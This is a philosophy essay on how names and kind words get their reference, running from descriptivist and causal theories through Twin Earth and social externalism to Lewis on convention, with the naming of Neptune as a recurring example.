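Almost anyone who has heard of Feynman knows that he is called "Feynman". William Kneale proposed that "Socrates" means "the individual called 'Socrates'", because being told that Socrates was called "Socrates" is trivial. Kripke answered that by this reasoning "horse" would mean "the things called 'horses'". He also thought the proposal was circular. If someone decides that "Glunk" will refer to the man he calls "Glunk", he hasn't picked anyone out. "The man to whom people attribute the incompleteness theorem" is circular too, since people attribute the theorem to Gödel by using his name, which must already refer to him.

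A speaker can escape the circle by relying on other speakers. P. F. Strawson suggested that one person's reference may depend on another's, so that "Cicero" might mean, for a particular speaker, "the man Jones calls 'Cicero'". Kripke imagined a speaker who believes he got the name from Jones but really got it from Smith. Jones uses it for a German spy, while Smith uses it for the Roman orator. Strawson's description picks out the spy, though the speaker is surely talking about the orator.

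This objection applies only if the description names a particular source. Kipper and Soysal, in *A Kripkean Argument for Descriptivism*, suggest "the person called 'Feynman' by those from whom I acquired the name", which works even if the speaker has forgotten who those people were. *In Defense of Historical Chain-Descriptivism* uses a similar description but requires a series of them, one for each speaker, going back to the name's first use.

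### Causal descriptivism

David Lewis, Fred Kroon and Frank Jackson generalised this idea into causal descriptivism. Kripke held that a name passes from speaker to speaker in a chain that goes back to its bearer. Causal descriptivists reply that speakers' descriptions mention this chain. Lewis thought Kripke had refuted only descriptions of "famous deeds and other distinctive peculiarities". He suggested that the right description might be "the place I have heard of under this name", and left the details of the relation to the causal theorists. No counterexample of Kripke's kind can refute this, because descriptivists can add to the description whatever relation turns out to connect names with their bearers.

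Jackson argued that speakers must have such descriptions in mind. They can say whom "Gödel" refers to in the story about Schmidt, and they can do the same for other imaginary cases. Something must guide these judgments, and Jackson took it to be an implicit description that speakers may be unable to state. Soames points out that Jackson's argument requires much more than Kripke's did. One clear judgment about one case is enough to refute a proposed description, but Jackson needs speakers to judge correctly in every possible case. Speakers may well disagree about some cases. If Mary sees Smith in the distance, mistakes him for Jones and says "Jones is raking leaves", it isn't obvious that "Jones" refers only to Jones.

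Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny made two objections, which Raatikainen endorses. The first is that every competent speaker would have to know the correct theory of reference, which philosophers are still looking for. Jackson can reply that the knowledge is implicit, as knowledge of grammar is. The second, which is harder to answer, is that if a chain of use connects "Feynman" with Feynman and is enough to make the name refer to him, a description of the chain is unnecessary. Soames adds that the explanation is backwards, since Feynman fits the description "the man my use of the name inherits as its referent" only because the name already refers to him.

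Kipper and Soysal have the best reply to this. They argue that the description does have work to do, and start from two principles that they think Kripke himself accepted:

- **Sufficient intentions:** if a speaker intends a word to refer to all and only the things with a certain property, then it does, and it does so because she intends it.
- **Necessary intentions:** if a word refers to certain things because of a relation they stand in to the speaker and the word, then she intends it to refer to all and only the things that stand in that relation.

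Suppose "Gödel" refers to Gödel because he is at the origin of the causal chain. The second principle then implies that speakers intend the name to refer to the person at the origin of that chain, and the first implies that this intention explains the reference. So the causal theory becomes a form of descriptivism.

Devitt rejects the second principle. He thinks a speaker needs the right intention when she picks up a name but not each time she uses it. Kipper and Soysal respond by defining intentions as dispositions to change one's beliefs. Suppose Ella learns that the person at the origin of her use of "Gödel" won the Einstein Award in 1951. If she intends "Gödel" to refer to that person, she becomes just as confident that Gödel won it. If she regarded the information as irrelevant, they argue, there would be no reason to think the chain fixed the reference of the name as she uses it.

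But Ella would probably change her beliefs in this way even if Kripke and Devitt were right. Anyone who realises, even dimly, that names get their reference from earlier speakers will treat news about the person at the origin of the chain as news about the bearer. Her disposition may not fix reference, then, but only show that she keeps track of what does. The argument also needs one kind of intention that satisfies both principles, whereas the first is most convincing for deliberate decisions about what a word will refer to and the second for much weaker dispositions.

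Causal descriptivism also can't explain how a name first gets its reference. The first person to use "Neptune" couldn't have meant "the planet other people call 'Neptune'", because nobody else called it that yet.

### Names introduced by description

Kripke agreed that descriptions sometimes fix the reference of a new name. The London police used "Jack the Ripper" for whoever had committed most of a series of murders. As another example, Gareth Evans made up the name "Julius" for whoever invented the zip. If Le Verrier had named the planet "Neptune" in the summer of 1846, before anyone had identified it, a description would have fixed that name's reference too, but the surviving records suggest that he didn't.

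Le Verrier was wrong about Neptune's orbit and mass, so those parts of his description cannot have fixed the reference of "Neptune". Kripke thought that a more cautious description fixes the reference in such cases. The remaining candidates for that description are the planet's effect on Uranus and its place in the sky.

A description based on the effect on Uranus is better, but it needs careful wording because Jupiter and Saturn disturb Uranus too. "The planet that causes the errors that remain after we allow for the known planets" fits only Neptune. Le Verrier had calculated the planet's position by assuming that it was disturbing Uranus. Suppose Galle had found a small planet near that position that had no effect on Uranus, and the planet disturbing Uranus was somewhere else. If Le Verrier had already named "whatever is disturbing Uranus", the name would have referred to the second planet.

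### What Le Verrier could have known without looking

Kripke held that if Le Verrier had introduced the name in this way, he would have known the following a priori:

**N:** If exactly one planet causes the errors in Uranus's motion, Neptune causes them.

N is contingent, meaning that it is true but might have been false. If something had knocked Neptune off course a million years ago, another planet might have caused the errors. Most philosophers had assumed that whatever we can know a priori could not have been false, so N would be an exception.

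Stalnaker's distinction between the two ways facts affect truth shows how N can have both features. In some possible world, another planet causes the errors. N, with the meaning it has in our world, is false of that world. But if Le Verrier had performed the same naming there, "Neptune" would have referred to the other planet, and N would have been true. In every world where he performs the naming, the sentence he utters is true.

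Keith Donnellan objected that knowing a sentence is true is different from knowing what it says. Salmon (2020), in *Naming and Non-necessity*, develops the objection by reconstructing the reasoning that seems to lead from one to the other. His example is a name for the length of the stick, but the reasoning is the same for Neptune:

1. If exactly one planet causes the errors, "Neptune" refers to it. (This is what Le Verrier stipulated.)
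2. So the sentence N is true.
3. The sentence N is true if and only if, if exactly one planet causes the errors, Neptune causes them.
4. So if exactly one planet causes the errors, Neptune causes them.

Salmon thinks the mistake is in line 3, which looks trivial but states what a sentence means in a particular language. If we translate line 3 into French and leave the quoted sentence in English, a French speaker who knows no English can learn only from experience whether it is true. Kripke could reply that by "a priori" he meant knowable without any experience beyond what it takes to know the language. Salmon argues that N fails this test too, because it is about a particular planet, and we can't learn what that planet does just by knowing the language.

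He supports this with the case of someone who has heard of stick S but never seen it, and who thinks it is about an inch long. She stipulates that "one metre" names its length. She then knows that "S is one metre long" is true, if S exists, but she doesn't know how long S is. Le Verrier, with his mistaken ideas about the planet, would have been in a similar position.

Kripke himself asked in a footnote whether someone who sets up a system of measurement thereby learns a new fact about the world, and thought it plausible that in some sense she doesn't. In lectures in 1986 he conceded that his original example was not a pure case of fixing a reference by description, because the person in it is looking at the stick. He tried a more careful sentence, roughly "If I am seeing a stick about a yard long and am under no illusion, the stick before me is one metre long". Salmon replies with a blindfolded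 person who knows another stick that happens to be exactly as long as S. She can think of that length, but until she takes off the blindfold she can only guess that the stick in front of her would be that long if she were seeing it.

Evans took a middle position. He accepted that "If anyone invented the zip, Julius did" is both contingent and knowable a priori, but he considered its contingency superficial. The sentence might have been false only in the sense that someone else might have invented the zip. Knowing that the sentence is true doesn't rule out any possibility about who invented the zip.

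This seems true of Le Verrier as well. He could have known without observation that N was true, but he would have learned nothing from this about where the planet was or whether there was one. Whether it would count as knowledge about Neptune depends on whether we can think about a particular thing just by naming it with a description. Donnellan and Salmon believe we can't, but they don't deny that the name would refer to the planet.

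Whatever Le Verrier could have known in this way, other users of the name could not. When Peirce denied that Neptune caused the errors in Uranus's motion, anyone who agreed with him could sensibly have asked whether some other planet did. Peirce changed his mind because of new observations, and thinking about what "Neptune" meant could not have settled the question.

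## The history of a name's use fixes its reference

Kripke and Donnellan both thought, contrary to descriptivists, that the history of a name's use fixes its reference. In their view, a child who knows only that Neptune is "some planet or other" can still refer to Neptune because her use of the name has the right history. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (1998) notes that this became known as the "causal" or "historical" theory, although both men regarded it as more of a picture than a theory. They disagreed about which history matters.

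### Baptism and transmission

In Kripke's *Naming and Necessity*, a name begins with a baptism, in which speakers pick out an object by pointing at it or describing it. They pass the name on to other people, who pass it on in turn, forming what Kripke compared to a chain. A speaker at the far end of the chain refers to whatever the first speakers baptised. She doesn't need to know anything that singles the object out or remember where she heard the name.

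Some causal links between a word and a thing don't make the word refer to that thing. If someone hears of Napoleon and names his pet aardvark "Napoleon", he and everyone who learns the aardvark's name from him have a historical connection with the Emperor of the French, but they are talking about the aardvark. Kripke therefore required that a person who learns a name intend to use it with the same reference as the person he heard it from. Every modern use of "Neptune" for the planet has a connection with the Romans who worshipped a sea god of that name, but Le Verrier knowingly gave the name to something new.

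Sider, in *Kripke's Theory of Reference*, turns the picture into an explicit theory. A use *U* of a name *N* refers to an object *x* if and only if there is a chain of uses of *N* such that:

1. each user after the first intends to refer to the same thing as the user before;
2. *U* is the last use in the chain;
3. the first use is a baptism of *x* as *N*.

Kripke did not go this far. He said he was too lazy to work out exact conditions, and he doubted that anyone could analyse reference in terms that don't mention it. One case also made him unsure whether his conditions were sufficient. A teacher makes up a story and tells his class that George Smith was the first man to square the circle. He thought of the name only because it is his neighbour's. The pupils intend to use the name as he does, and a causal chain leads back to the neighbour, but it isn't clear that they have a false belief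 about that man.

Kripke's picture is only partly causal. People learn a name by hearing or reading it, which is a causal process. But the learner's intention to use the name with the same reference is a state of mind that is already about reference, and so is the baptiser's decision to name a particular thing. Kripke acknowledged that he was taking the notion of the learner's intention for granted. His picture explains how an ignorant speaker's reference depends on other people's, but it doesn't explain the contents of their intentions.

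Devitt, in *Reflections on Naming and Necessity*, tries to minimise what the causal theory requires of speakers' minds. He objects that John Searle and others took Kripke to require speakers to intend to preserve a name's reference every time they use it, and not only when they learn it. That requirement would give each speaker a description after all. For Devitt, learning a name gives a speaker an ability, and she refers to the bearer because that ability has the right causal history, even if she doesn't realise that she borrowed the name from anyone. In ordinary cases, he says, the first users also fix the name's reference without descriptions, by perceiving the object and attending to it, which he calls a grounding.

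Donnellan was interested in the history of a speaker's thoughts rather than the history of a word. He imagined an omniscient observer of history working out whom a speaker means by "Socrates". The observer sees that the speaker has read translations of certain dialogues, that their author modelled a character on a man he knew, and that this is why the speaker says that Socrates was snub-nosed. The referent is that man, even if nobody called him "Socrates" in his lifetime. Bianchi and Bonanini (2014), in *Is there room for reference borrowing in Donnellan's historical explanation theory?*, conclude that speakers in Donnellan's theory never borrow a reference from earlier speakers, but fix it anew each time on whomever they have in mind.

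In one of Donnellan's examples, a student who has read the philosopher J. L. Aston-Martin talks for an hour at a party to a man he mistakes for Aston-Martin. Donnellan thought that when the student later says "Last night I met J. L. Aston-Martin", he refers to the philosopher, and what he says is false. But when he adds that someone tripped over Aston-Martin's feet, he refers to the man at the party. Kripke would say instead that the name refers to the philosopher both times, although the student has someone else in mind the second time. Kripke's verdict is more useful to a theory of what words mean in a shared language, because a name's meaning shouldn't change partway through a story.

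### The chain behind one use of "Neptune"

Speaks (2018), in *Kripke's alternative picture of reference (91-97)*, separates two questions that descriptivists answered together, namely how a name first gets its reference and how the name keeps that reference. Both questions have fairly good answers for "Neptune".

Suppose a girl in a classroom today asks how far away Neptune is. She learned the name from her teacher, who learned it from a textbook, whose writers learned it from their teachers and from older books. Most of these links left no record, but the earliest did. Airy, Galle and Encke learned the name from Le Verrier's letters of 1 October 1846, and the Paris newspapers that first printed it also got their news from him. So the chain seems to begin with Le Verrier in the last days of September, when he knew that Galle had found the planet.

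In Kripke's terms, Encke was passing on a name he had just received, though his exclamation in Berlin sounded like a baptism. His mistake about who had chosen the name doesn't affect its reference, since for Kripke only a speaker's actual source matters. Le Verrier later disliked the name but couldn't withdraw it, because by November other people were using it for the planet.

The picture also explains why the planet is called "Neptune" rather than "Janus" or "Oceanus". All three names had adequate baptisms, but hardly anyone passed on "Janus" or "Oceanus". Descriptions can't explain the difference, because astronomers associated much the same ones with all three names.

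### Gold and other kinds

In his third lecture, Kripke extended the picture to words for natural kinds. He imagined people introducing "gold" as a word for the substance that makes up the items over there, or almost all of them, since some might be iron pyrites, or fool's gold. The word then passes from speaker to speaker as a name does. It applies to anything made of the same substance as most of the original samples, even if nobody yet knows what that substance is. Chemists later discovered that gold is the element with atomic number 79.

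Kripke asked what we would say if gold's yellow colour turned out to be an optical illusion. He thought newspapers would report that gold is not really yellow. If "gold" meant "yellow metal of a certain sort", they would have to report that there was no gold. There was probably never an actual baptism of gold. The imaginary ceremony stands for a long period in which people used a word for samples that were mostly the same stuff.

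It is unclear how many general words work like this. Devitt thinks a speaker may be able to pick up "sloop" without knowing that a sloop has a single mast with a mainsail and a jib, but perhaps not without knowing that it is a boat. "Planet" is a poor fit too. Astronomers arguing about Pluto had to adopt a definition because the old planets shared no hidden nature that could settle the matter.

### Madagascar

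Gareth Evans argued in 1973 that Kripke's account can't be right as it stands, because names sometimes change their reference even though everyone means to preserve it. He took his main example from a book on place names by Isaac Taylor. According to Taylor, "Madagascar" is a corrupt form of a name for part of the African mainland, which Marco Polo transferred to the island when he misunderstood a report from Malay or Arab sailors. Polo intended to use the name as the sailors did, and those who learned it from his book intended to use it as he did. Kripke's conditions therefore imply that people who say "Madagascar" today are talking about part of the mainland, when they are plainly talking about the island.

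Polo never in fact saw the island, as Michaelson (2022) points out in *The Vagaries of Reference*. The Portuguese captain Diogo Dias came upon it around 1500, after a storm or wind drove him off course, and called it "Saint Lawrence", although his maps probably showed a large island named "Madagascar" in the area. John Burgess, in *Madagascar revisited* (2014), places the decisive shift in the sixteenth century. But Evans's argument doesn't depend on these details. He also imagined someone mixing up two babies soon after one was christened Jack. Everybody goes on using "Jack" in what they take to be the old way, and the other boy grows up with the name.

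In an addendum to his lectures, Kripke suggested that speakers' present intention to refer to the island with "Madagascar" overrides their earlier intention to preserve the name's reference, because people use names to communicate and everybody now uses this one for the island. This seems right, but it leaves open when a present intention is strong enough. The observer who points her telescope at a faint star and says "That's Neptune" also has a present intention to refer to what she sees, but she has simply made a mistake.

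Evans proposed that a name refers to the dominant source of the information that speakers associate with it. He imagined getting to know a man slightly before the man's identical twin secretly takes his place. At first, most of what Evans believes comes from the original man, so he is wrong about who is in the room. Years later, nearly all of it comes from the twin, so he is right about who is in the room but wrong about when they first met. In between, neither man is the dominant source. Reference depends on where the information came from, not whom it fits. The amount from each source isn't decisive, because some information matters more to the speaker's reasons for being interested in the person.

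This works well for "Neptune". Le Verrier's mistakes about the planet's orbit and mass don't matter, because he was working from irregularities in the motion of Uranus that Neptune caused. It works for "Madagascar" too, because nearly everything people now believe about Madagascar comes from the island.

In *The Varieties of Reference*, published after his death in 1980, Evans put more weight on the community. Sainsbury (2025) explains in *"Adequate Ideas" and Proper Names* that Evans distinguished the producers of a naming practice from its consumers. Producers use the name in their dealings with its bearer. Consumers rely on what producers have found out and can't add new information of their own. For the name "Neptune", astronomers are producers and the girl in the classroom is a consumer. Her mistakes therefore don't affect the name's reference, but it could change if astronomers began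 to use the name in their dealings with a different planet.

Devitt kept the causal theory but dropped the assumption that a single baptism fixes a name's reference for good. On his account, a speaker grounds a name again each time she perceives its bearer and uses the name for it. Astronomers have grounded "Neptune" in the planet many times since 1846, so the name still refers to the planet even if one observer mistakenly applies it to a star. When sailors began to call the island "Madagascar", they grounded the name in a new place, and as such uses multiplied, the name came to refer to the island.

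Michaelson objects that Devitt has to say how much an old use counts against a new one, and how much more a use counts if the speaker is looking at the object. The causal theory was appealing partly because it avoided this kind of weighted voting, which Searle's cluster of descriptions required. Devitt's account also has an odd consequence in Michaelson's simplified version of the story, in which Dias and his crew call the island "Madagascar" as soon as they see it. They could live there for months, using the name to find their way about, and still be saying false things about the mainland.

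Michaelson proposes instead that people can baptise things without meaning to. Whether they have done so may depend on what happens afterwards, just as Louis Armstrong's improvised singing on "Heebie Jeebies" was the first instance of scat only because a style grew out of it. A mistaken use of a name was a baptism if it turns out to be the first significant step towards a settled practice of using the name for a new object, and just a mistake if nothing comes of it. Michaelson admits that many people will find it counterintuitive that later events help to determine what a speaker referred to. He also allows that Dias could have been both taking part in the old practice and starting a new one with the same words.

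Sainsbury denies that any name has changed its reference. In his view, David Hume and David Kaplan share a "generic" name, which is only a template for names, and each has a "specific" name of his own. On this account, Polo tried and failed to join the sailors' practice, and a new specific name that sounds just like the old one came into use. Kripke's condition then needs only the small amendment that the learner's intention to preserve the reference must succeed.

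This keeps Kripke's account technically consistent, but we still have to explain what makes an intention of this kind fail, and saying that it fails when the reference changes doesn't explain it. The sailors and Polo had the same sort of intention as people who pass names on successfully. The difference is that people later came to use the word in dealing with the island. Evans, Devitt and Michaelson all explain the shift by those dealings, which a single baptism and a good intention don't account for. Devitt's version lacks exact weights, but that seems to me no great defect in itself, since "Madagascar" may have had no definite reference for some decades.

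### The planet, its surface and its moon

The light that Galle saw on 23 September 1846 came from the side of Neptune facing the Earth and showed the planet during a few hours of its existence. Some of the light also came from its moon Triton, which nobody had yet noticed. His experience therefore had several causes: the planet, part of its surface, a brief stretch of its history (philosophers call this a time-slice) and the planet together with its moon. The qua problem is how to determine which of these causes the name "Neptune" came to stand for. *Qua* is Latin for "as", and the name refers to the question of what Galle and Le Verrier named the object as. Tying the name to the effect on Uranus instead of the sighting doesn't solve the problem, because Neptune and its moons pull on Uranus together.

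Kind terms raise the same problem. A gold ring is a sample of gold, metal, solid matter and jewellery, so someone who points at it to introduce a word could mean any of these.

Multiple groundings rule out some of the candidates for a name's referent. Astronomers have seen Neptune at different times and from different angles, and Voyager 2 photographed it from close by in 1989, so no single patch of its surface or time-slice was involved in every grounding. But the planet and its largest moon were both there each time. *On Causal Theories of Proper Names* argues that the problem also affects Evans's theory, because a planet's surface is as much a source of information as the planet itself.

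Devitt and Kim Sterelny answered, in their textbook *Language and Reality*, that the person who introduces a name must think of the object, perhaps unconsciously, under some general category, such as "animal" or "material object". The name refers to the thing of that category that causes the person's experience. If there is no such thing, the baptism fails, so someone who mistakes a shadow for a cat and tries to name it hasn't named the shadow.

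The category can't be too specific. Lalande took Neptune for a star in 1795. If he had named it, the name would surely have referred to Neptune, but if the category had to be "star", he would have named nothing. "Heavenly body" gives the right result and still excludes surfaces, time-slices and pairs of bodies. Evans also thought it too demanding to require that people know what sort of thing an object is before they can think about it.

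Devitt and Sterelny thereby concede that reference is partly descriptive. Their view still differs from descriptivism, because "heavenly body" fits countless things and only the causal link selects Neptune from among them. The girl in the classroom doesn't need even this description, since she borrows the name from others. But the content of the thought "heavenly body" still needs explaining. If it came from samples, the qua problem arises again for those samples, and if it came from something else, the causal theory of names depends on a different theory of thought.

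### Names without bearers

"Vulcan" has a history much like that of "Neptune", except that there was no planet to name. Noonan (2021), in *Kripke Was Right Even If He Was Wrong*, stresses that a name introduced in error is quite different from a name in fiction. Le Verrier and the journalists who wrote about Vulcan were trying to refer to a planet, whereas Conan Doyle was only pretending to refer to a detective. Kripke thought that we can learn nothing about how names work from cases like Conan Doyle's, because the author pretends that the conditions for naming are met, whatever they are. Sainsbury adds deceptive names, such as "Major William Martin", a British officer who never existed, and names that people introduce too early. For example, a couple may call the daughter they hope for "Jane" and paint Jane's room, but never have a child.

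In *Speaking of Nothing*, Donnellan used the history of a name to explain how a statement like "Vulcan does not exist" can be true. The uses of "Neptune" trace back to a planet, but those of "Vulcan" trace back to events that rule out any referent, which Donnellan called a block. His rule is that "*N* does not exist" is true if and only if the history of the uses in which people tried to refer with *N* ends in a block. One of his examples was Jacob Horn, the supposed author of a diary of colonial America that historians exposed as a forgery. Donnellan thought that if Horn did not exist, no statement that ascribes a property to him is true.

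The history of "Vulcan" ends in a block even though it leads back to Mercury, whose motion Le Verrier was trying to explain, and to whatever Lescarbault saw in 1859. Those things existed and caused people to use the name, but neither is its bearer, because Le Verrier meant to name a planet inside Mercury's orbit and neither was one. The partly descriptive answer to the qua problem therefore also helps to identify blocks.

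Donnellan's rule gives the conditions under which "Vulcan does not exist" is true, but he didn't claim that it gives the sentence's meaning. Some philosophers have taken the sentence to mean that the name "Vulcan" does not refer. *Empty Names, Presupposition Failure and Metalinguistic Negation* traces a version of this view to Frege and reports a disagreement about whether Donnellan also held it. The view gives the sentence the right truth value, but a French astronomer who knows only the name "Vulcain" can believe that Vulcan doesn't exist without having any belief about the English name.

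Sainsbury avoids this by changing the logic. For "Neptune", a semantic theory can include the clause:

For every *x*, "Neptune" refers to *x* if and only if *x* is Neptune.

A similar clause for "Vulcan" causes trouble in classical logic because it implies that Vulcan exists. In negative free logic, every simple sentence that contains a name without a bearer is false. "*x* is Vulcan" is then false of everything, so "Vulcan" refers to nothing, and the clause is still true. *What to Say When There Is Nothing to Talk About* (Dumitru and Kroon, 2008) describes the aim as an account on which "Vulcan doesn't exist" is both intelligible and literally true. Such a clause states what the name means, and the history in Donnellan's theory can explain why English speakers use a name with that meaning.

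Kripke also held that we can't correctly describe any possible situation as one in which Vulcan exists. A planet inside Mercury's orbit might have caused the irregularities in that orbit, but many different possible planets could have done so, and nothing makes one of them Vulcan. Noonan thinks descriptivists can accept Kripke's conclusion too, so it doesn't count in favour of the historical picture.

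### Justified belief instead of a causal chain

In *Fixing Reference* (2015), Imogen Dickie argues that causal contact matters to reference because it usually gives us justified beliefs. She starts from two principles. If a belief that Neptune is cold is about a certain object, it is true if and only if that object is cold. If the belief is well justified, the believer would be unlucky if it were false, and it is no mere accident if it is true. From these she concludes that a person's body of beliefs is about an object if and only if the way the person justifies them makes it bad luck if they fail to match that object, and not merely good luck if they do match it.

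Galle's beliefs about the new planet came from watching it through a good telescope, so it would have been bad luck if they had failed to match Neptune. The girl in the classroom relies on testimony that goes back to observers like him. The chain of use matters in this account because it carries information about the planet. Present-day beliefs about Madagascar rest on surveys, photographs and visits, so they are likely to match the island. It is less clear which place Polo's beliefs were likely to match, and he may not have been thinking of either.

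Le Verrier is a harder case because his error may not have been bad luck. He placed the planet too far away partly because he relied on the Titius–Bode rule, which had no theory behind it. Dickie can reply that Le Verrier's belief about the distance was poorly justified and so doesn't bear on what he was thinking about. But she then needs a standard of good justification that we can apply without first knowing which planet he had in mind.

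Mathematical words are a problem for every account that starts from causal contact, because numbers have no causal effects. Kripke allowed for baptism by description, and his treatment of "π" fits this. The description "the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter" fixes the reference, and the symbol then names that number rigidly. William Jones used the symbol in this sense in 1706, Leonhard Euler made it popular, and mathematicians have passed it on ever since. But the number played no causal role in starting this chain of use, and the description works only for people who can already refer to ratios. Evans thought that being the third number in the series of numbers distinguishes 3 from everything else, but identifying it this way also requires that we can think about the series.

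Dickie's account of thoughts about ordinary objects doesn't easily extend to numbers. A proof can justify a belief about numbers without any causal contact with them, but this justification doesn't determine which objects the belief is about. Mathematicians can construct many different series of sets that have exactly the structure of the natural numbers, each with its own set in the place of 3. Beliefs such as "3 is prime" fit all of these series equally well once we interpret the rest of arithmetic to match.

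Logical words are even harder to explain by the history of their use. A semantic theory can treat "and" as standing for a function, but nobody points at a function, and speakers who have never heard of truth functions use the word correctly. Its meaning seems to depend on their inferring "Neptune is cold" from "Neptune is cold and Neptune is blue", and accepting the longer sentence when they accept both of its parts. Speakers learn "and" from one another, but that history explains only how they came to share this use.

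## The practices of a community fix reference

Many philosophers think that facts about groups fix what words mean. The naming of Neptune supports their view. Le Verrier couldn't withdraw the name when he came to detest it. Hardly anyone adopted "Oceanus", so it is not a name of the planet in English today.

"Oceanus" arguably did refer to a planet, since its first readers knew which one Challis and Adams meant. But the two men couldn't by themselves make the word a name in a language that other people speak. Social views are more convincing about what a word means in a shared language than about what one person can refer to when she uses a word for the first time.

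### Twin Earth

In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), Hilary Putnam argued against a pair of traditional assumptions. One is that knowing what a word means is just being in a certain psychological state. The other is that a word's meaning determines its extension, the set of things it is true of. Together they imply that if two people are in the same psychological state, their words apply to the same things. Putnam meant only narrow psychological states, which don't require anything to exist besides the person who has them. Jealousy of a rival isn't narrow, because it requires the rival to exist.

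Putnam's counterexample is Twin Earth, a planet almost exactly like ours. The liquid in its lakes looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, and people there call it "water", but it isn't H₂O. Putnam shortened its long chemical formula to XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart, and scientists would have needed about another fifty years to discover the difference. Oscar₁ on Earth and Oscar₂ on Twin Earth were alike then in appearance, feelings and inner monologue, yet Oscar₁'s word "water" applied to H₂O and Oscar₂'s applied to XYZ.

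Putnam supported this verdict with an account of such words close to Kripke's of "gold". Someone who points to a glass and says "This is water" conveys that anything else is water if it is the same liquid as what is in the glass, though she will withdraw the explanation if the glass turns out to contain gin. An English speaker who called XYZ "water" in 1750 would therefore have made a mistake, which later chemists could correct without changing the word's meaning.

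Critics often object that the Oscars can't be exact duplicates because human bodies are mostly water, but the example would work as well with another substance. Descriptivists have a better reply, which is that both Oscars might think of water as "the liquid that actually fills the lakes around here". That description picks out H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth, so the example doesn't refute every form of descriptivism. But it does show that what a description picks out can depend on the speaker's surroundings, which is enough for externalism. "We're all externalists now," the philosopher Sarah Sawyer told the New Statesman (2025), though this is a slight exaggeration, as some philosophers still defend a kind of content that duplicates must share.

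### The division of linguistic labour

Putnam said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. His concept of each was the same, that of a common deciduous tree, but his word "elm" still applied only to elms and his word "beech" only to beeches. He explained this by the division of linguistic labour. In a community that cares about gold, some people wear gold rings, others sell them and a few can tell whether a ring is really gold. Everyone needs the word, but only a few need a reliable test, since the others can consult them. Putnam compared such words to a steamship, which takes a crew to operate, and said philosophers had thought of words too much as tools like hammers, which one person can use alone.

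He hypothesized that every human community has at least some words whose criteria only some of their users know. He didn't think every word worked this way. "Chair" needs no experts, and neither did "water" before the rise of chemistry. He suggested that sociolinguists investigate whether the simplest societies are exceptions.

The story of the two Oscars doesn't depend on the division of labour, since there were no experts on water in 1750, but another of Putnam's stories does. On this version of Twin Earth, pots and pans are made of molybdenum, which people there call "aluminum", and only a metallurgist could tell them from our aluminum ones. Ordinary speakers on the two planets may have exactly the same thoughts about their pans, but each speaker's word "aluminum" applies to whichever metal the experts around her call by that name.

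Astronomers play the same role for "Neptune". The girl in the classroom can't find the planet in the sky, but she defers to people who can, meaning that she uses the name to refer to whatever they refer to. Deference explains how her word gets its reference from theirs, but somebody has to use the word without deferring, and that person's reference needs another explanation. Even experts' tests don't fix the reference of a substance word like "gold", since a metal could pass all the tests known in 1750 and still not be gold.

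### Arthritis

Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, extended the argument from words to thoughts, and from natural kinds to words that any dictionary can define. His thought experiment has three steps:

1. A man has had arthritis for years and has many true beliefs about it. He comes to fear that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised, but he gives up the belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.
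2. Now imagine that he has lived the same life up to that visit, with the same diseases, the same experiences and the same words in his ears and mouth. The only difference is in other people. Doctors, lexicographers and informed lay people in this community apply "arthritis" to various other rheumatoid ailments as well, in a way that covers his use of it for the pain in his thigh.
3. In the second situation, the word "arthritis" doesn't mean arthritis, and the man has no other word that does. It is hard to see how he could have acquired the concept. So he doesn't believe that he has arthritis in his thigh, or that he has had arthritis for years.

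The man's body and experiences are the same in both situations, but the contents of his beliefs differ. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* defines social externalism as the view that these contents depend essentially on the norms of a person's social environment.

Burge's arthritis case and the story of the Oscars vary different things. Between Earth and Twin Earth in 1750, the liquid varies, and nobody knows more about it than Oscar does. In the arthritis case, the diseases stay the same and only other people's usage varies. In a later paper, *Other Bodies*, Burge wrote that a person's mental states may depend on the nature of the physical environment or on how others in the person's community specify it. He also drew a different conclusion from Twin Earth than Putnam, who had concluded that meanings "just ain't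 in the head". According to a review of Burge's essay collection *Foundations of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his arguments show that the two Oscars also think different thoughts. Meanings can then be in the head, but the outside world helps determine which meanings they are.

The word "planet" is a real example. A boy who hasn't heard about the definition that astronomers adopted in 2006 says "Pluto is a planet", and what he says is false. If the astronomers had voted the other way, his statement would have been true, even with no difference in Pluto or in his picture of the solar system.

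Some philosophers reply that Burge's patient never had the ordinary concept of arthritis, but a wider concept of his own, and that his only mistake was to think other people used the word for it too. But if so, he should have told the doctor that he meant something else by "arthritis". Instead he treated the doctor's remark as a correction of his belief about his illness. This seems a good answer for people who are ready to accept correction, as most of us are when doctors explain medical words. It doesn't show that the community would fix the content of a stubborn person's thoughts, or that every word works like this. McKinsey argues that Burge's examples don't support the common conclusion that all general terms have socially dependent meanings.

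### Lewis on convention

Putnam and Burge take it for granted that words have meanings in a community. David Lewis tried to explain what gives them those meanings. He started from the idea that language rests on convention. W. V. Quine had objected that people could hardly have agreed on their first language without already having a language. Lewis's definition of convention doesn't require an agreement.

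Suppose that an almanac in Paris and one in London must each print a name for the new planet. Paris would like "Le Verrier" and London would like "Neptune", but both care more about matching than about getting their way. We can put this in numbers, with Paris's satisfaction first:

| | London prints "Neptune" | London prints "Le Verrier" |
|---|---|---|
| Paris prints "Neptune" | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Paris prints "Le Verrier" | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

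If each expects the other to print "Neptune", neither can do better by printing anything else, and the same is true of "Le Verrier". Which name they should print depends only on what each expects of the other, so an accident that affects those expectations can settle the choice permanently. Lewis called such situations coordination problems and thought of conventions as self-sustaining solutions to them.

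In his mature definition, of 1975, a regularity *R* is a convention in a population if and only if these conditions hold, with few exceptions:

1. Everyone conforms to *R*.
2. Everyone believes that the others conform to *R*.
3. This belief gives each person a good and decisive reason to conform as well.
4. People generally prefer that everybody conform to *R* rather than everybody except one.
5. *R* has at least one alternative, which people can't normally follow at the same time as *R*, and which would meet conditions 3 and 4 if people expected one another to follow it.
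6. All of this is common knowledge. Everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

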